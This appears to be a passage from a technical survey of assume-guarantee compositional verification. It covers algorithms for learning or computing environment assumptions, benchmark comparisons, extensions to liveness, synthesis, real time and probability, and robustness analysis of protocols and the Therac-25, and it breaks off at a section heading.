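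No single way of regrouping was best for every system, so the tool runs four strategies in parallel and returns the first answer. One keeps all the pieces separate, two combine most of them into one large component, and the last checks the whole system with the model checker TLC. With a ten-minute limit on a laptop with 32 GB of memory, the tool verified 32 of 33 models, compared with 24 for TLC alone using the same number of parallel threads. TLC ran out of time on one model of a lock server, which the tool verified in about three seconds using 61 states.

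TLC was faster on 14 models, the new tool on 11, and they tied on eight. Whole-system checking was the fastest of the four strategies on 18 of the 32 models that the tool verified. The tool's gains came mainly from systems that split into at least four pieces, where it was faster than TLC in all but one case. Running whole-system checking alongside the compositional strategies largely avoids the risk of a bad division, but requires extra processors.

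Newer comparisons show a similar pattern in a related problem, learning a model of an unknown system from its behaviour. *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (2025) applies alphabet refinement to this task. *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) compares learning each part separately with two methods that learn the system as a single automaton. Learning the parts separately solved 213 of 240 cases, while the single-automaton methods solved 175 and 89. Its advantage was greatest on the larger systems, but it failed on 13 cases that at least one of the other methods solved.

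## Finding a smaller assumption that is still sufficient

When a model of the environment M₂ is available, a proof does not need the weakest assumption. Any assumption between two limits will do. It must allow every sequence of interface actions that M₂ can perform, or M₂ will violate it. It must also forbid every harmful trace, or the component M₁ will not be safe under it. If H is the set of harmless traces, and L(M₂) covers only interface actions, an assumption A is sufficient when

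L(M₂) ⊆ L(A) ⊆ H.

A sufficient assumption A must allow every trace of the environment M₂ and no trace outside H, the language of the weakest assumption. A may allow or forbid the harmless traces that M₂ never performs. Choosing well among these can give A far fewer states than either M₂ or the weakest assumption.

Suppose the interface has two actions, *a* and *b*. The environment performs *a* at most twice and never performs *b*. The component fails if *b* occurs anywhere except as the first action.

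| | What it allows | States |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | up to two *a*'s, no *b* | 3 |
| Smallest sufficient assumption | any number of *a*'s, no *b* | 1 |
| Weakest assumption | only *a*'s, except that the first action may be *b* | 2 |

The environment needs three states to count the *a*'s, the weakest assumption needs two to record whether anything has happened, and "never *b*" needs only one. The difference in size can be arbitrarily large. If the environment may perform *a* up to 1,000 times, and *b* is harmful only after the first 1,000 actions, the environment and the weakest assumption have 1,001 states each, while "never *b*" still has one. L* cannot propose "never *b*", just as it could not propose the one-state assumption that forbids *c* in the earlier counting example.

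### Searching for the smallest automaton

An automaton *separates* two sets of traces if it accepts everything in one and rejects everything in the other. The smallest sufficient assumption is the smallest automaton that separates the environment's traces from the harmful ones. Finding it is NP-complete for deterministic automata, but Gupta, McMillan and Fu (2007), in *Automated Assumption Generation for Compositional Verification*, argued that it was worth doing anyway. Compositional verification is meant to make the amount of computation grow with the sum of the sizes of the two parts instead of their product. If the assumption is small, an amount of computation exponential in its size may be acceptable.

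Their method collects sample traces:

1. Find the smallest DFA that accepts the environment traces and rejects the harmful traces collected so far.
2. Check whether M₂ satisfies this candidate and whether M₁ is safe under it. If both checks succeed, stop.
3. Otherwise, look at the counterexample. If M₂ can perform it and it is harmful, the system is unsafe. If only one of these is true, add it to the samples and return to step 1.

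No candidate is larger than the smallest sufficient assumption, because that assumption also classifies the samples correctly. So the first candidate that passes both checks has the fewest states possible. The loop ends because only finitely many automata are that size or smaller, and each round rules out at least one.

For step 1, the program arranges the samples in a tree and tries to merge its nodes into as few groups as possible. Suppose the samples in the small example are ⟨a, a⟩, which the environment can perform, and ⟨a, b⟩, which is harmful. The tree has four nodes: the start, *a*, *aa* and *ab*. The first three must accept, since every beginning of an environment trace is also an environment trace, and *ab* must reject. A SAT solver, a program that solves systems of true-or-false constraints, checks whether one group is enough, then two, and so on. Accepting and rejecting nodes cannot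 share a group, and if two nodes share one, the same action must lead from both to the same group. Two groups are enough here. From the accepting group, *a* leads back to the same group and *b* leads to the rejecting one, so the resulting assumption is "never *b*".

Hardware makes the problem harder because each wire between the two parts doubles the alphabet, and the samples contain only a tiny fraction of the letters. Gupta and colleagues fill in the missing transitions with a *decision tree*, which predicts the next state from the values of a few wires. If a prediction is wrong, the next check produces a counterexample. A patent application by Gupta and McMillan (2009), *Method, system, and computer program product for generating automated assumption*, gives an example in which two bits move through a register with eight positions. The property to verify is that both bits can be 1 at the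 last position only if both were 1 at the first position at some earlier time. The smallest sufficient assumption has three states.

On the hardware benchmarks of Gupta and colleagues, L* never reduced the number of states. By contrast, *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* describes learned assumptions as often much smaller than the environment. Part of the difference may be that the teacher Gupta and colleagues describe answers "no" for every trace that M₂ cannot perform, so the target of L* is the environment's own language instead of the weakest assumption. Their exact method beat two standard ways of checking the whole system on many of the benchmarks, but these were synthetic circuits that the researchers built to imitate common situations in hardware.

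### Learning with three answers

The sampling method uses no membership queries, and it can need a number of rounds exponential in the sizes of the automata it has to separate. *Learning Minimal Separating DFA's for Compositional Verification* (Chen, Farzan and colleagues, 2009) reintroduces membership queries. Its algorithm, LSep, extends the observation table of L* so that an entry can be + (the environment can perform the trace), − (the trace is harmful) or ? (neither). If a trace is both + and −, the system violates the property and the algorithm stops.

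For the small example, the first closed table is:

| Prefix | Role | λ |
|---|---|---|
| λ | in S | + |
| b | in S | ? |
| b, b | in S | − |
| a | extension | + |
| b, a | extension | ? |
| b, b, then any action | extension | − |

The table gives an automaton with three states, one for each prefix in S. LSep then merges states to make the automaton smaller. It can treat the "?" state as accepting or rejecting, but each action must again lead from all the states in a merged group to the same group. LSep can't merge the "?" state with the start state, because *b* leads from the start state to the "?" state and from the "?" state to the rejecting state. All three would then have to merge, but the start state is accepting. LSep can merge the "?" state with the rejecting state, and the result is again "never *b*".

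This answer happens to be the smallest, but the table alone does not guarantee that. The three-state automaton marks ⟨a, a, a⟩ as +, but the trace should be "?" because the environment performs *a* at most twice. Such mistakes could rule out the smallest assumption, so the exact version of LSep finds and corrects them before it merges any states. After that, every sufficient assumption agrees with the automaton's + and − answers, so the smallest automaton that agrees with them cannot be larger than the smallest sufficient assumption.

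If the smallest DFAs for the environment's traces and the harmful traces have p and q states, and the longest counterexample has length m, LSep makes at most O((pq)² + pq log m) membership queries and at most 4pq − 1 checks of whether one language contains another. The whole problem is still hard despite the modest number of queries, because finding the best way to merge states is NP-complete and p and q can be exponential in the size of a nondeterministic component.

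Chen and colleagues first tested the exact version on randomly generated pairs of automata. With an average of 42 states, LSep took 0.84 seconds and the 2007 method took 431.5 seconds. With 124 states, LSep took 10.9 seconds, and the 2007 method solved none of the problems within the 4,000-second limit. The generator guaranteed that a fairly small separating automaton existed, which suits methods that look for one.

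For verification they used a faster version that skips the correction step and merges states by a rule of thumb, so it may miss the smallest assumption. They ran it on 89 problems from the LTSA collection that Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke had assembled, with a limit of 10,000 seconds and without alphabet refinement. They left out 10 problems with one-state assumptions and 30 that no method solved. Among the remaining 49, LSep was the fastest of the three assumption-finding methods on 30, L* on 14 and the 2007 method on five. These are some of the results, with the number of DFA states in each assumption:

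| Problem | LSep | L* | 2007 method | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1, 2 components | 0.1 s, 3 states | 170 s, 74 states | 32 s, 3 states | 0.08 s |
| No. 1, 4 components | 1.6 s, 3 states | unfinished | 219 s, 3 states | 4.2 s |
| No. 15, 2 components | 1,477 s, 88 states | unfinished | 5,992 s, 3 states | 0.8 s |
| No. 22, 4 components | 11 s, 3 states | unfinished | 170 s, 3 states | 33 s |
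| No. 23, 2 components | 92 s, 9 states | 8.9 s, 37 states | unfinished | 0.1 s |

In eight of the 14 problems where L* did best, its assumption was almost as large as the component combined with the property, so compositional verification had little to gain. Even small assumptions usually did not make it faster than checking the whole system, which beat all three methods on 45 of the 49 problems. LSep was faster than the whole-system check only on problems 1 and 22, with three or four components. Chen and colleagues point out that in a few families the time for LSep grew more slowly as components were added, so LSep might be faster on larger systems.

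### Starting from a coarse picture of the environment

Methods based on separating automata use the environment as a source of example traces. *Automated Assume-Guarantee Reasoning by Abstraction Refinement* (Bobaru, Păsăreanu and Giannakopoulou, 2008) instead builds the assumption from the environment's states. Its method, AGAR, starts with all the states of M₂ in one group, which can perform every interface action at any time, and splits groups only when a false alarm requires it.

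If some state in one group can reach a state in another by an action, the assumption has a transition for that action between the groups. M₂ therefore satisfies every assumption that AGAR produces, and the model checker only has to test the component. When this test fails, AGAR replays the counterexample on M₂. If M₂ can perform it, the violation is real. Otherwise, the replay stops at a group where the states M₂ could be in cannot take the next step but other states can. AGAR separates these two kinds of state and repeats the test.

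In the communication channel, the first assumption has one state and allows *send*, *output* and *ack* in any order. Input fails under it with the trace ⟨output⟩, but this is a false alarm because the real Output component cannot start with *output*. Output has three states, and only the one after *send* can perform *output*. AGAR splits that state off into a second group. In the new assumption, *send* leads from the first group to the second, *output* leads back, and *ack* can happen only in the first. Input is safe under this two-state assumption, which proves the channel correct after one split. Bobaru and colleagues show an L* run on the same channel that needed four conjectures and ended with four states, though the run described earlier also ended with two states.

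AGAR needs at most as many refinements as M₂ has states, and in the worst case it ends with M₂ itself. It does not guarantee the smallest assumption, but its assumptions can be nondeterministic, and a nondeterministic automaton can be exponentially smaller than the deterministic one that L* would need for the same language.

Bobaru and colleagues compared AGAR with L* on the gas station, Chiron and NASA models from the earlier experiments, using the same kind of machine and a 30-minute limit. They first divided the systems in ways that favoured L*. AGAR did at least as well as L* in more than half the cases, but performed poorly when M₂ was large. For Chiron's second property with five event handlers, M₂ had 129,228 states, and AGAR reached the time limit, while L* without alphabet refinement took 676 seconds.

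They then divided each system into two parts of similar size. AGAR was faster in 14 of 21 cases, and used less memory and found a smaller assumption in 16. With alphabet refinement, AGAR took 3 seconds and reached 5 states on the gas station with three customers, while L* took 81 seconds and reached 59. But on Chiron's third property with five handlers, AGAR took 430 seconds and reached 42 states, while L* took 7 seconds and needed 3. Alphabet refinement generally helped L* more than AGAR.

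### Learning formulas instead of states

The methods described so far measure an assumption by its number of states, but a short formula can describe a very large automaton. A 20-bit counter has over a million states, yet a short rule gives each bit's next value. *Implicit learning*, introduced for assumptions in 2010, looks for such formulas directly. One formula describes the assumption's starting states, and another describes its transitions by relating the current values of true-or-false variables to their next values.

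The learner is CDNF, an algorithm for learning Boolean formulas that, like L*, uses membership queries and conjectures. A membership query tests whether one assignment of values satisfies the formula, and the teacher answers it using the environment's own formulas. For a conjecture, the teacher checks that the assumption covers everything the environment does and that the component is safe under it. If the component fails, the teacher checks whether the environment can produce the behavior that caused the failure. If it can't, that behavior serves as a counterexample for correcting the formula. Model checkers that work with formulas can use the learned assumption directly, whereas an assumption from L* must first be converted.

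In the original experiments, implicit learning outperformed a formula-based check of the whole system on three families of models, each adjustable in size. Three families are too few to show how often real designs have assumptions with short formulas.

### An invariant for each component

A model checker explores a protocol with a fixed number of participants. To prove the protocol correct for any number, verifiers usually look for an *inductive invariant*, a condition that holds at the start, is preserved by every step of the system and implies the safety property. Like a loop invariant, it is hard to find. Dardik and Kang divide this work between components. Each component gets a *local* invariant, which only that component's own steps have to preserve, and the proof of this can use the component's assumption. The conjunction of the local invariants is an inductive invariant for the whole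 system.

In a simplified two-phase commit, the property is that no resource manager aborts while another commits. The resource managers cannot ensure this alone, so they rely on the transaction manager to guarantee that if any of them has committed, all of them have prepared, and that if any has aborted on the transaction manager's instruction, none has committed. Dardik and Kang express this assumption through past actions because the two components share actions but no variables.

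The method was tested on the full protocol, in which the network can delay, drop and reorder messages. Endive, a tool that infers invariants, took 34.8 seconds on the whole system and 15.4, 30.4 and 6.1 seconds on the three components. Running the components in parallel therefore saves only about 4 seconds, while running them one after another takes 51.9 seconds, longer than the whole system.

The advantage was clearer for the MongoDB protocol. Endive failed on the whole system and on two of the three components, but found an invariant for the smallest component in 20 seconds. Dardik and Kang wrote the other invariants by hand. The machine-checked proofs for the three components had 61, 123 and 188 steps, compared with 1,686 for the whole system. They also chose the divisions and wrote every assumption by hand, so these figures measure only the benefit of a good assumption once it has been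 found. Generating the assumptions automatically, and possibly computing the weakest ones in the same logic, is future work.

### Smallest or weakest

A small assumption only establishes whether M₁ is safe with this particular M₂, though it stays useful after M₂ changes if the new version also satisfies it. In the MongoDB proof, for example, the component that handles logs relies on each term having at most one leader. Dardik and Kang suggest that developers could replace the election scheme with any other that keeps this guarantee.

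If the new environment violates a small assumption, the system may still be safe, but the tool has to compute another assumption to find out. For example, an environment that performs *b* once, as its first action, violates "never *b*" but satisfies the weakest assumption. The weakest assumption never has to be recomputed for the same interface, so the extra computation is easier to justify for a component that many customers will use or whose environment changes often.

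Finding the smallest assumption is useful only with a model of the environment. Without one, there is no lower limit on the behavior the assumption must allow, so a one-state assumption that forbids every action protects any component that can be protected at all.

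## Assumptions for liveness, unbounded data, real time and probability

For finite-state components and safety properties, the weakest assumption is unique and computable because whether an environment is safe depends only on its finite traces, and a finite automaton can recognise the harmless traces. For other requirements or components, either part of this argument can fail. Sometimes the weakest assumption is still unique but has no finite description. In other cases, there are several sufficient assumptions, but none is weaker than all the others.

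### Liveness

A *liveness* property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every *input* to the communication channel is eventually followed by an *output*. No finite trace violates this property, because the output could still come, so there is no error state from which to search backward. An environment that refuses every action satisfies any safety assumption but violates this property.

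The assumption therefore has to describe infinite traces. A *Büchi automaton* can do this with finitely many states, some of which are accepting. It accepts an infinite trace if some run on that trace visits accepting states infinitely often. The channel requirement needs two states, "an output is due" and "no output is due", and only the second is accepting. The sets of traces that Büchi automata recognise are called *ω-regular*.

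For a fixed component, the weakest assumption is still unique. It consists of the traces on which the component meets the requirement, whatever its internal choices. It must include finite traces as well as infinite ones, because an environment may stop after a few interface actions while the component continues alone. If assumptions can describe only infinite behaviour, the two-premise rule cannot verify some correct systems.

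L* learns sets of finite sequences, so it cannot learn a Büchi automaton directly. *Extending Automated Compositional Verification to the Full Class of Omega-Regular Languages* (Farzan, Chen and colleagues, 2008) solves this by learning a set of finite sequences that determines the infinite ones. Two different ω-regular sets always differ on some trace that ends in a repeating loop, which can be written as u$v, meaning u once and then v forever. For example, "input $ send" stands for one *input* followed by endless *send* actions. The sequences u$v that represent members of an ω-regular set form an ordinary regular set, which an Angluin-style learner can find and then convert into a Büchi automaton.

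### When the component does not exist yet

In *synthesis*, a program constructs the component, here a controller, from a specification of what the controller must do. If no controller can meet the specification in every environment, the designer needs an assumption about the environment. In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) looked for a weakest such assumption and found that there can be more than one.

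In their example, the controller has one output, which is high or low at each step. It must either hold the output high until signal 1 arrives, or hold it low until signal 2 arrives. "Signal 1 eventually arrives" is a sufficient assumption, because the controller can then hold its output high. "Signal 2 eventually arrives" is sufficient for the same reason, with the output held low. A unique weakest assumption would have to allow everything that either of these allows, which is every case where at least one signal eventually arrives. That assumption is not sufficient, because the controller has to set its output without information about which signal will arrive. Once a controller exists, its output is settled and the weakest assumption is unique again.

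Comparing assumptions by the traces they allow can also be misleading. Suppose a controller must answer each request in the next step but never answer twice in a row. The natural assumption is that the environment never makes two requests in a row. A weaker assumption adds the alternative "or the controller at some point answers without a request". It is sufficient only for a controller that never answers without a request, so it restricts the controller instead of the environment.

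### Assumptions that the controller can defeat

A synthesis tool usually looks for a controller that satisfies "if the assumption holds, then the guarantee holds". This is also true whenever the assumption fails, so a controller can satisfy it by making the environment break the assumption. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) compare this to a coach who promises to win if no player is injured, and then keeps the promise by injuring a player.

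Their technical example is a controller that must grant every request in the next step. The assumption is that the environment makes infinitely many requests but never repeats one before receiving a grant. A controller that never grants anything satisfies the specification, because the environment must then wait forever after its first request and cannot meet the assumption that it makes infinitely many.

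Chatterjee and colleagues exclude such assumptions, including the one about requests, by requiring that the environment can satisfy the assumption whatever the controller does. But Bloem and colleagues consider a condition of this kind rather strong. A common alternative requires the controller to keep its safety guarantees for as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. This rules out the controller that never grants, because it misses a deadline before the environment has violated any assumption. But if the guarantee only requires a grant *eventually*, there is no deadline to miss, so the alternative doesn't rule out this controller.

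Even a reasonable assumption leaves the controller's behavior unspecified after the assumption fails. Bloem and colleagues imagine an air traffic system designed on the assumption that fewer than 100 planes will arrive at once. If 100 or more arrive, the controller can stop serving all of them and still satisfy its specification. Some synthesis methods therefore require the controller to tolerate a limited number of violations of the assumption, provided it has enough time to recover between them.

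### Minimal and permissive assumptions

Chatterjee and colleagues generate assumptions from a game in which the controller and the environment take turns choosing edges in a finite graph. Their method first finds the states from which the two could still meet the specification by cooperating, and forbids the environment's edges that leave this region. These edges are the unique smallest set whose removal keeps success possible without restricting the controller, and finding them takes polynomial time.

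The second step adds fairness conditions. Each requires the environment to take a certain edge infinitely often if the game returns to the start of that edge infinitely often. Finding the smallest sufficient set of these conditions is NP-hard, so the method instead starts with a condition on every environment edge and removes one at a time as long as the rest are sufficient. No condition can be removed from the final set without making it insufficient, but a different set might be smaller.

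In one of their examples, from hardware design, a controller must eventually grant every request but must not grant directly after a *cancel* or another grant. If the environment cancels at every step, the controller cannot meet both requirements. Forbidding *cancel* entirely would be sufficient, but the resulting controller could ignore the signal. The generated assumption is weaker than that, though Chatterjee and colleagues wrote a still weaker one by hand.

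Anand, Mallik and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis*, dropped minimality and required assumptions to be *permissive*, meaning they allow every run that satisfies the specification. This matters when tools build components separately and one component's assumption becomes a requirement on another. In one example, a component has to settle in a certain state forever, and the other component's specification allows this. An assumption that is sufficient but not permissive could still force the first component to leave that state repeatedly, so it could never meet both requirements.

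Their assumptions combine three kinds of condition:

- The environment never takes a certain edge.
- It takes a certain edge only finitely often.
- If the game keeps returning to the start of any edge in a group, the environment takes at least one edge of the group infinitely often. (Some games need this condition only if certain other states also recur.)

The groups make the assumptions less strict, because separate fairness conditions would require both of two edges even when either would be enough. The algorithm takes time proportional to at most n⁴ for a game with n states.

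Anand and colleagues compared their tool, SImPA, with GIST, an older tool that uses only forbidden edges and fairness conditions on single edges. GIST was no longer available, so they re-implemented it, with a change that let it stop earlier. On 230 games from a synthesis competition, the results were:

| | SImPA | GIST |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 65 s | 1,079 s |
| Reached the one-hour limit | 0 | 59 |
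| Found no sufficient assumption | 0 | 20 |

SImPA was faster on every game. The 20 failures are unsurprising, because some games have no sufficient assumption that GIST can express. On a standard problem where an arbiter shares a resource between two clients, SImPA took 0.01 seconds and GIST took 6.44. SImPA's assumption was also less restrictive than the handwritten one researchers normally use.

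A permissive assumption is still not a unique weakest one. In the example with two signals, a permissive assumption would have to depend on the controller's output. Roughly, signal 1 must arrive if the controller holds the output high, and signal 2 must arrive if the controller holds the output low. This assumption forbids some runs that "signal 1 eventually arrives" allows, such as one in which the output stays low and only signal 1 arrives.

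*Compositional High-Quality Synthesis*, by Dewes and Dimitrova, extends this kind of work to specifications that score a run between 0 and 1 instead of only accepting or rejecting it. Suppose one component must raise its output infinitely often, but a shared rule forbids this in the step after another component has raised its own. The first component must then assume that the second keeps its output low infinitely often. The method refines such assumptions step by step, and on a set of examples it outperformed synthesizing the whole system at once.

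### Unbounded data

Integers and queues can give a component infinitely many states. An example is a buffer that can hold any number of items, where *put* adds an item, *get* removes one, and a *get* from an empty buffer is an error. The weakest assumption is still unique, and it requires that the number of *get* actions never exceed the number of *put* actions. But no finite automaton can express this assumption, because it would have to count without limit.

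Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu combine learning with *predicate abstraction*, which groups states by which of a finite list of conditions they satisfy. With the single condition n > 0, the buffer has two groups, empty and non-empty. Two abstractions can then stand in for the real component:

- The *may* abstraction has a transition between two groups if at least one state in the first group can make it. It includes everything the component can do, and possibly more.
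- The *must* abstraction has the transition only if every state in the first group can make it. All its behaviour is real, but some behaviour may be missing.

In the may abstraction, the buffer can be either empty or non-empty after a *get* from a non-empty buffer. An assumption computed from this abstraction therefore requires a *put* directly before every *get*. This keeps the real buffer safe but is too strong, because it forbids ⟨put, put, get, get⟩. The must abstraction does not reach an error on that trace, so it does not prove the trace harmful.

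Calculating weakest preconditions along the trace then refines the abstraction. The last *get* is safe only if n > 0 before it, which requires n > 1 before the previous *get*. Adding n > 1 to the list makes the assumption allow this trace, though it still forbids three *put* actions followed by three *get* actions. Each further such condition weakens the assumption, but no finite number of them produces the weakest assumption. If the actual environment never stores more than a few items, a few conditions are enough for the proof.

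*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* models programs as finite automata whose actions are program statements, and proves that their weakest assumptions are not always regular. In its example, M₂ can set x and y to 0, add 1 to either any number of times, and then perform *sync*, after which the property requires x = y. The harmless traces have equal numbers of additions to x and y. Recognizing them again requires unlimited counting, so L* cannot finish learning this set.

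The tool therefore learns the traces of M₂ itself, which are regular because M₂ is a finite automaton. Like the earlier methods, it can stop as soon as a conjecture is sufficient. For two components with 64 states each, it took 95 seconds and found an assumption with seven states. In another case, where M₂ had 256 states, it took 4.9 seconds, but the assumption had 92 states.

The weakest assumption is regular if the programs and the property contain no tests on data. With tests, some traces cannot happen, such as x := 3 followed by the test x ≥ 4. A finite automaton can still classify all the possible traces if no environment trace leads to both possible and impossible runs. This automaton may not be unique, because it can either allow or forbid the impossible traces.

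If the system violates the property, the tool tries to repair M₂. In one example, M₂ reads a password of at least four digits and sends it to M₁, which doubles it and sends it back. The property requires the result to stay below 2⁶⁴, and a password of 2⁶³ violates this. The tool writes the failing run as a formula φ over the variables of both programs. It then computes the weakest condition on M₂'s variables that blocks the run, which is that φ is false for all values of M₁'s variables. In this example the condition simplifies to "the password is less than 2⁶³", and the tool adds it to M₂ as a check. In the next round, the tool proves the repaired system correct.

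Repair took two to five rounds for most of the faulty test programs, but it may never end. When a failing run contains no tests on data, the tool must remove it from M₂ directly, and a loop can produce infinitely many such runs. In one test with a loop, removing them one at a time reached the time limit. A more aggressive method left an empty program, which is safe but useless. A third method, which blocked the last transition of each failing run, produced a working repair.

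### Real time and continuous signals

The simplest way to represent time is a *tick* action that occurs, for example, once a second. If a reply must arrive within five seconds, a sixth *tick* without a reply leads to the error state. The deadline is then an ordinary safety property, and the weakest assumption is unique and finite. The calculation must treat *tick* as an action the environment cannot block, like the uncontrollable events in supervisory control. Otherwise an environment could satisfy the assumption by stopping time.

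Ticks are less suitable if events can happen at any moment. A *timed automaton* has clocks that measure real time since their last reset, and its transitions can depend on their values. The harmless timed traces still form a unique weakest assumption, but the subset construction may no longer work. Suppose that whenever an action *a* occurs, a component may start a hidden timer, in which case it fails if *b* occurs exactly one second later. The environment cannot observe the timer, so it has to avoid *b* exactly one second after every *a*. Since any number of *a*'s can occur within a second, a deterministic automaton with a fixed number of clocks cannot record all their times.

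Learning methods for timed systems avoid the problem by using restricted automata that can always be made deterministic. In an *event-recording automaton*, for example, each action has one clock, which resets whenever that action occurs, so an observer can always work out the clock values. However, the weakest assumption may lie outside the restricted class.

For physical components such as engines, the inputs vary continuously and engineers may have only a simulator. Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and Puranic (2020), in *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models*, treat the search for an assumption as a classification problem. They label each input signal as good or bad, depending on whether the resulting output meets the requirement. A learning algorithm then searches for a formula in a logic of timed signals that separates the two groups. For example, the formula might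 require that the input never stay above some level for more than two seconds. Because the formula is learned from a finite sample, it is not proved to be the weakest assumption. It is not proved sufficient either, because an untested input could satisfy it and still cause a failure.

### Probability

If the environment behaves randomly, we often want to know how likely a failure is rather than whether one is possible. This likelihood cannot be calculated from a set of traces alone, because two environments can have the same traces even though one corrupts one message in a thousand and the other corrupts half of them.

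Adding a probability to each trace is not enough either. Suppose the environment performs *ready*, then *go*, and then *heads* or *tails* with equal probability. Between *ready* and *go*, the component bets on one of the two, and the system fails if the bet is right. The model does not specify how the component chooses, so the analysis must consider the worst case. If the environment tosses the coin at *go*, the probability of failure is one half. If it tosses the coin at *ready*, the bet can depend on the result, and in the worst case failure is certain. The environment's traces have the same probabilities in both cases, so they cannot distinguish the two. A tree of possible runs can, because it shows when the outcomes separate.

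In *Learning Probabilistic Systems from Tree Samples*, Komuravelli, Păsăreanu and Clarke (2012) therefore learn assumptions that are probabilistic systems, in which each transition leads to a probability distribution over next states. An environment satisfies an assumption if the assumption can *simulate* it, which means the assumption can match every step the environment takes, including the probabilities.

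For example, an assumption could state that the environment corrupts at most 10% of messages. After *send*, it moves with probability 0.1 to a state B that allows both *deliver* and *corrupt*, and with probability 0.9 to a state G that allows only *deliver*. Now take an environment that corrupts 5% of messages. Its 0.05 probability of corruption matches part of B. Its 0.95 probability of clean delivery is split, with 0.9 matching G and 0.05 matching the rest of B, so the environment satisfies the assumption. An environment that corrupts 20% does not, because B has room for only 0.1. (Where such error rates come from for a camera-based system is a separate question.)

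Checking simulation takes polynomial time, whereas comparing systems by the probabilities of their traces is undecidable. But several incomparable assumptions can each be sufficient for simulation, even without probabilities. Suppose a component performs *c* by itself and then accepts *a* or *b*, and the specification has two branches, "*c* then *a*" and "*c* then *b*". An environment that offers only *a* or only *b* is acceptable. One that offers both is not, because after *c* the system can still do either, while each branch of the specification allows only one. A comparison of traces would accept all three.

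When simulation fails, the checker returns a tree with probabilities as a counterexample. Komuravelli and colleagues collect these trees as positive samples, which the assumption must simulate, and negative samples, which it must not. If some assumption fits the samples, joining all the positive trees at their roots gives one that does, but it is as large as the samples. The learner makes this assumption smaller by grouping states, and does not use membership queries because it would have to guess the probabilities in each tree as well as its shape.

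Learning an unknown system from such trees is undecidable in general. It becomes decidable if each counterexample is a finite piece of an actual run with its real probabilities, which the simulation checker can guarantee. With ordinary grouping of states, the learner then always terminates. Komuravelli and colleagues describe the result as the first complete and fully automated learning framework for compositional verification of probabilistic systems. An earlier method based on L* might never stop, and its proof rule could not prove every correct system correct. If the learner must propose an assumption with the fewest possible states in every round, the problem is undecidable again, and Komuravelli and colleagues' procedure for this case may run forever.

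## Checking, monitoring and testing against a generated assumption

A generated assumption can correctly separate safe environments from unsafe ones and still be useless. If any environment is safe, then one that blocks every action is also safe, so the assumption may be satisfied only by environments that do nothing useful. Engineers should therefore check that a sensible environment could satisfy the assumption before trying to show that the real one does.

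### Assumptions that only a useless environment satisfies

If the writer in the earlier mutex example is faulty and enters its critical section without taking the lock, the environment cannot detect whether the writer is inside, so it can never safely enter its own critical section. In practice, the weakest assumption allows the environment only to take and release the lock.

The assumption's transitions don't show this directly because of the sink state. After two *E.acquire* actions in a row, the assumption allows every action, including *E.enterCS*, so a search of the assumption alone would find that the environment can enter. The search has to run on the assumption and the component together. Mutex blocks the second *E.acquire*, so the sink state is unreachable and the model checker finds no run in which the environment enters.

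The same search finds assumptions that require a lock to stay locked. Suppose a worker thread starts when the environment sends it a signal, and breaks the safety property whenever it gets a certain lock. The assumption then allows the environment to send the signal only if it takes the lock first and never releases it. If an engineer asks the model checker for a run in which the worker gets the lock, it finds none.

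Some actions can happen once and never again, so a second check looks for reachable states from which the useful action is no longer possible. The 2005 version of the direct construction already excludes deadlocks, but a component can keep running without ever performing the useful action. Passing both checks shows only that the environment *can* let the component work, because whether it will is a liveness property that they don't establish.

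An assumption can also be this strict because its alphabet is too small, as with the communication channel when the alphabet did not include *send*. The remedy is then a larger alphabet rather than a new component.

### How much deviation a component tolerates

Designers usually have a particular environment in mind, such as an operator who follows the manual. If that environment satisfies the assumption, they can ask how far the real environment may depart from the expected one. Zhang, Garlan and Kang (2020), in *A Behavioral Notion of Robustness for Software Systems*, define a component's *robustness* as the traces its weakest assumption allows but the expected environment never performs. They leave out the sink state because otherwise every sequence the component refuses would count as robustness.

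This set of traces is often infinite, so the tool groups traces that leave the expected behaviour from the same state and by the same action, and reports the shortest trace in each group. It can then look for the fewest faults, such as lost messages, that would explain a reported trace.

They tried this on two network protocols, with a perfectly reliable channel as the expected environment. The *alternating bit protocol* labels its messages alternately 0 and 1 and resends each one until an acknowledgement with the same label arrives. The tool found 107 groups of deviations that the protocol tolerates. Lost, duplicated or corrupted messages explained 99 of them. In the other eight, the sender receives an acknowledgement that the receiver never sent, which a malicious channel could cause. Nobody had known that the protocol could tolerate this. The number 107 means little in itself, because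 the same fault at a different point in the exchange counts as a separate group.

The second protocol was a naive one that assumes the channel is reliable. Zhang and colleagues expected it to tolerate nothing, but the tool reported four groups, all involving corrupted labels. The safety property allowed these because it required only that inputs and outputs alternate, whatever their labels. A surprisingly permissive assumption may therefore mean that the property is too weak.

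Engineers can also use robustness to compare designs. Zhang and colleagues modelled a radiation therapy machine similar to the Therac-25, whose design flaws led to several deaths. An operator may select X-ray by mistake, go back, select the much weaker electron beam, confirm and fire. If the machine is still switching modes, it delivers an X-ray beam without the part that spreads it out. In a redesigned version, the fire key works only after the switch is complete. The new design tolerated every deviation that the old one did, as well as three groups of deviations that the old one did not.

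A set of traces describes single runs, but a changed environment is often easier to picture as a machine or person with new options. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes a deviation as a set of transitions added to the environment model. With this definition, there may be no single largest safe deviation. Suppose the environment has states 1, 2 and 3, its only transition is an action *a* from 1 to 2, and the system fails if *a* happens more than twice. Adding either an *a* from 2 to 3 or an *a* from 3 to 2 is safe, but adding both lets the environment perform *a* forever.

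Their tool returns all the largest safe sets. It starts by adding every possible transition, then computes which ones a controller would have to disable to avoid the error. Its worst-case running time is exponential in the number of combined states of the environment, component and property. Users can exclude deviations that are physically impossible or of no interest.

In Meira-Góes and colleagues' model, both the Therac-25 and its predecessor, the Therac-20, are safe when the operator follows the normal procedure, so ordinary model checking does not distinguish them. The Therac-20 is strictly more robust because it has hardware interlocks, which the Therac-25 lacked, that prevent an X-ray beam from firing until the correct filter is in place. They then changed the Therac-25's software to ignore the keyboard until the filter is in place, which made it exactly as robust as the Therac-20.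 A related project at Carnegie Mellon University, CMU SODA's *Behavioral Robustness of Software System Designs*, calls redesigning a system to tolerate more deviations *behavioral robustification*.

### Proof on a model, then on the code

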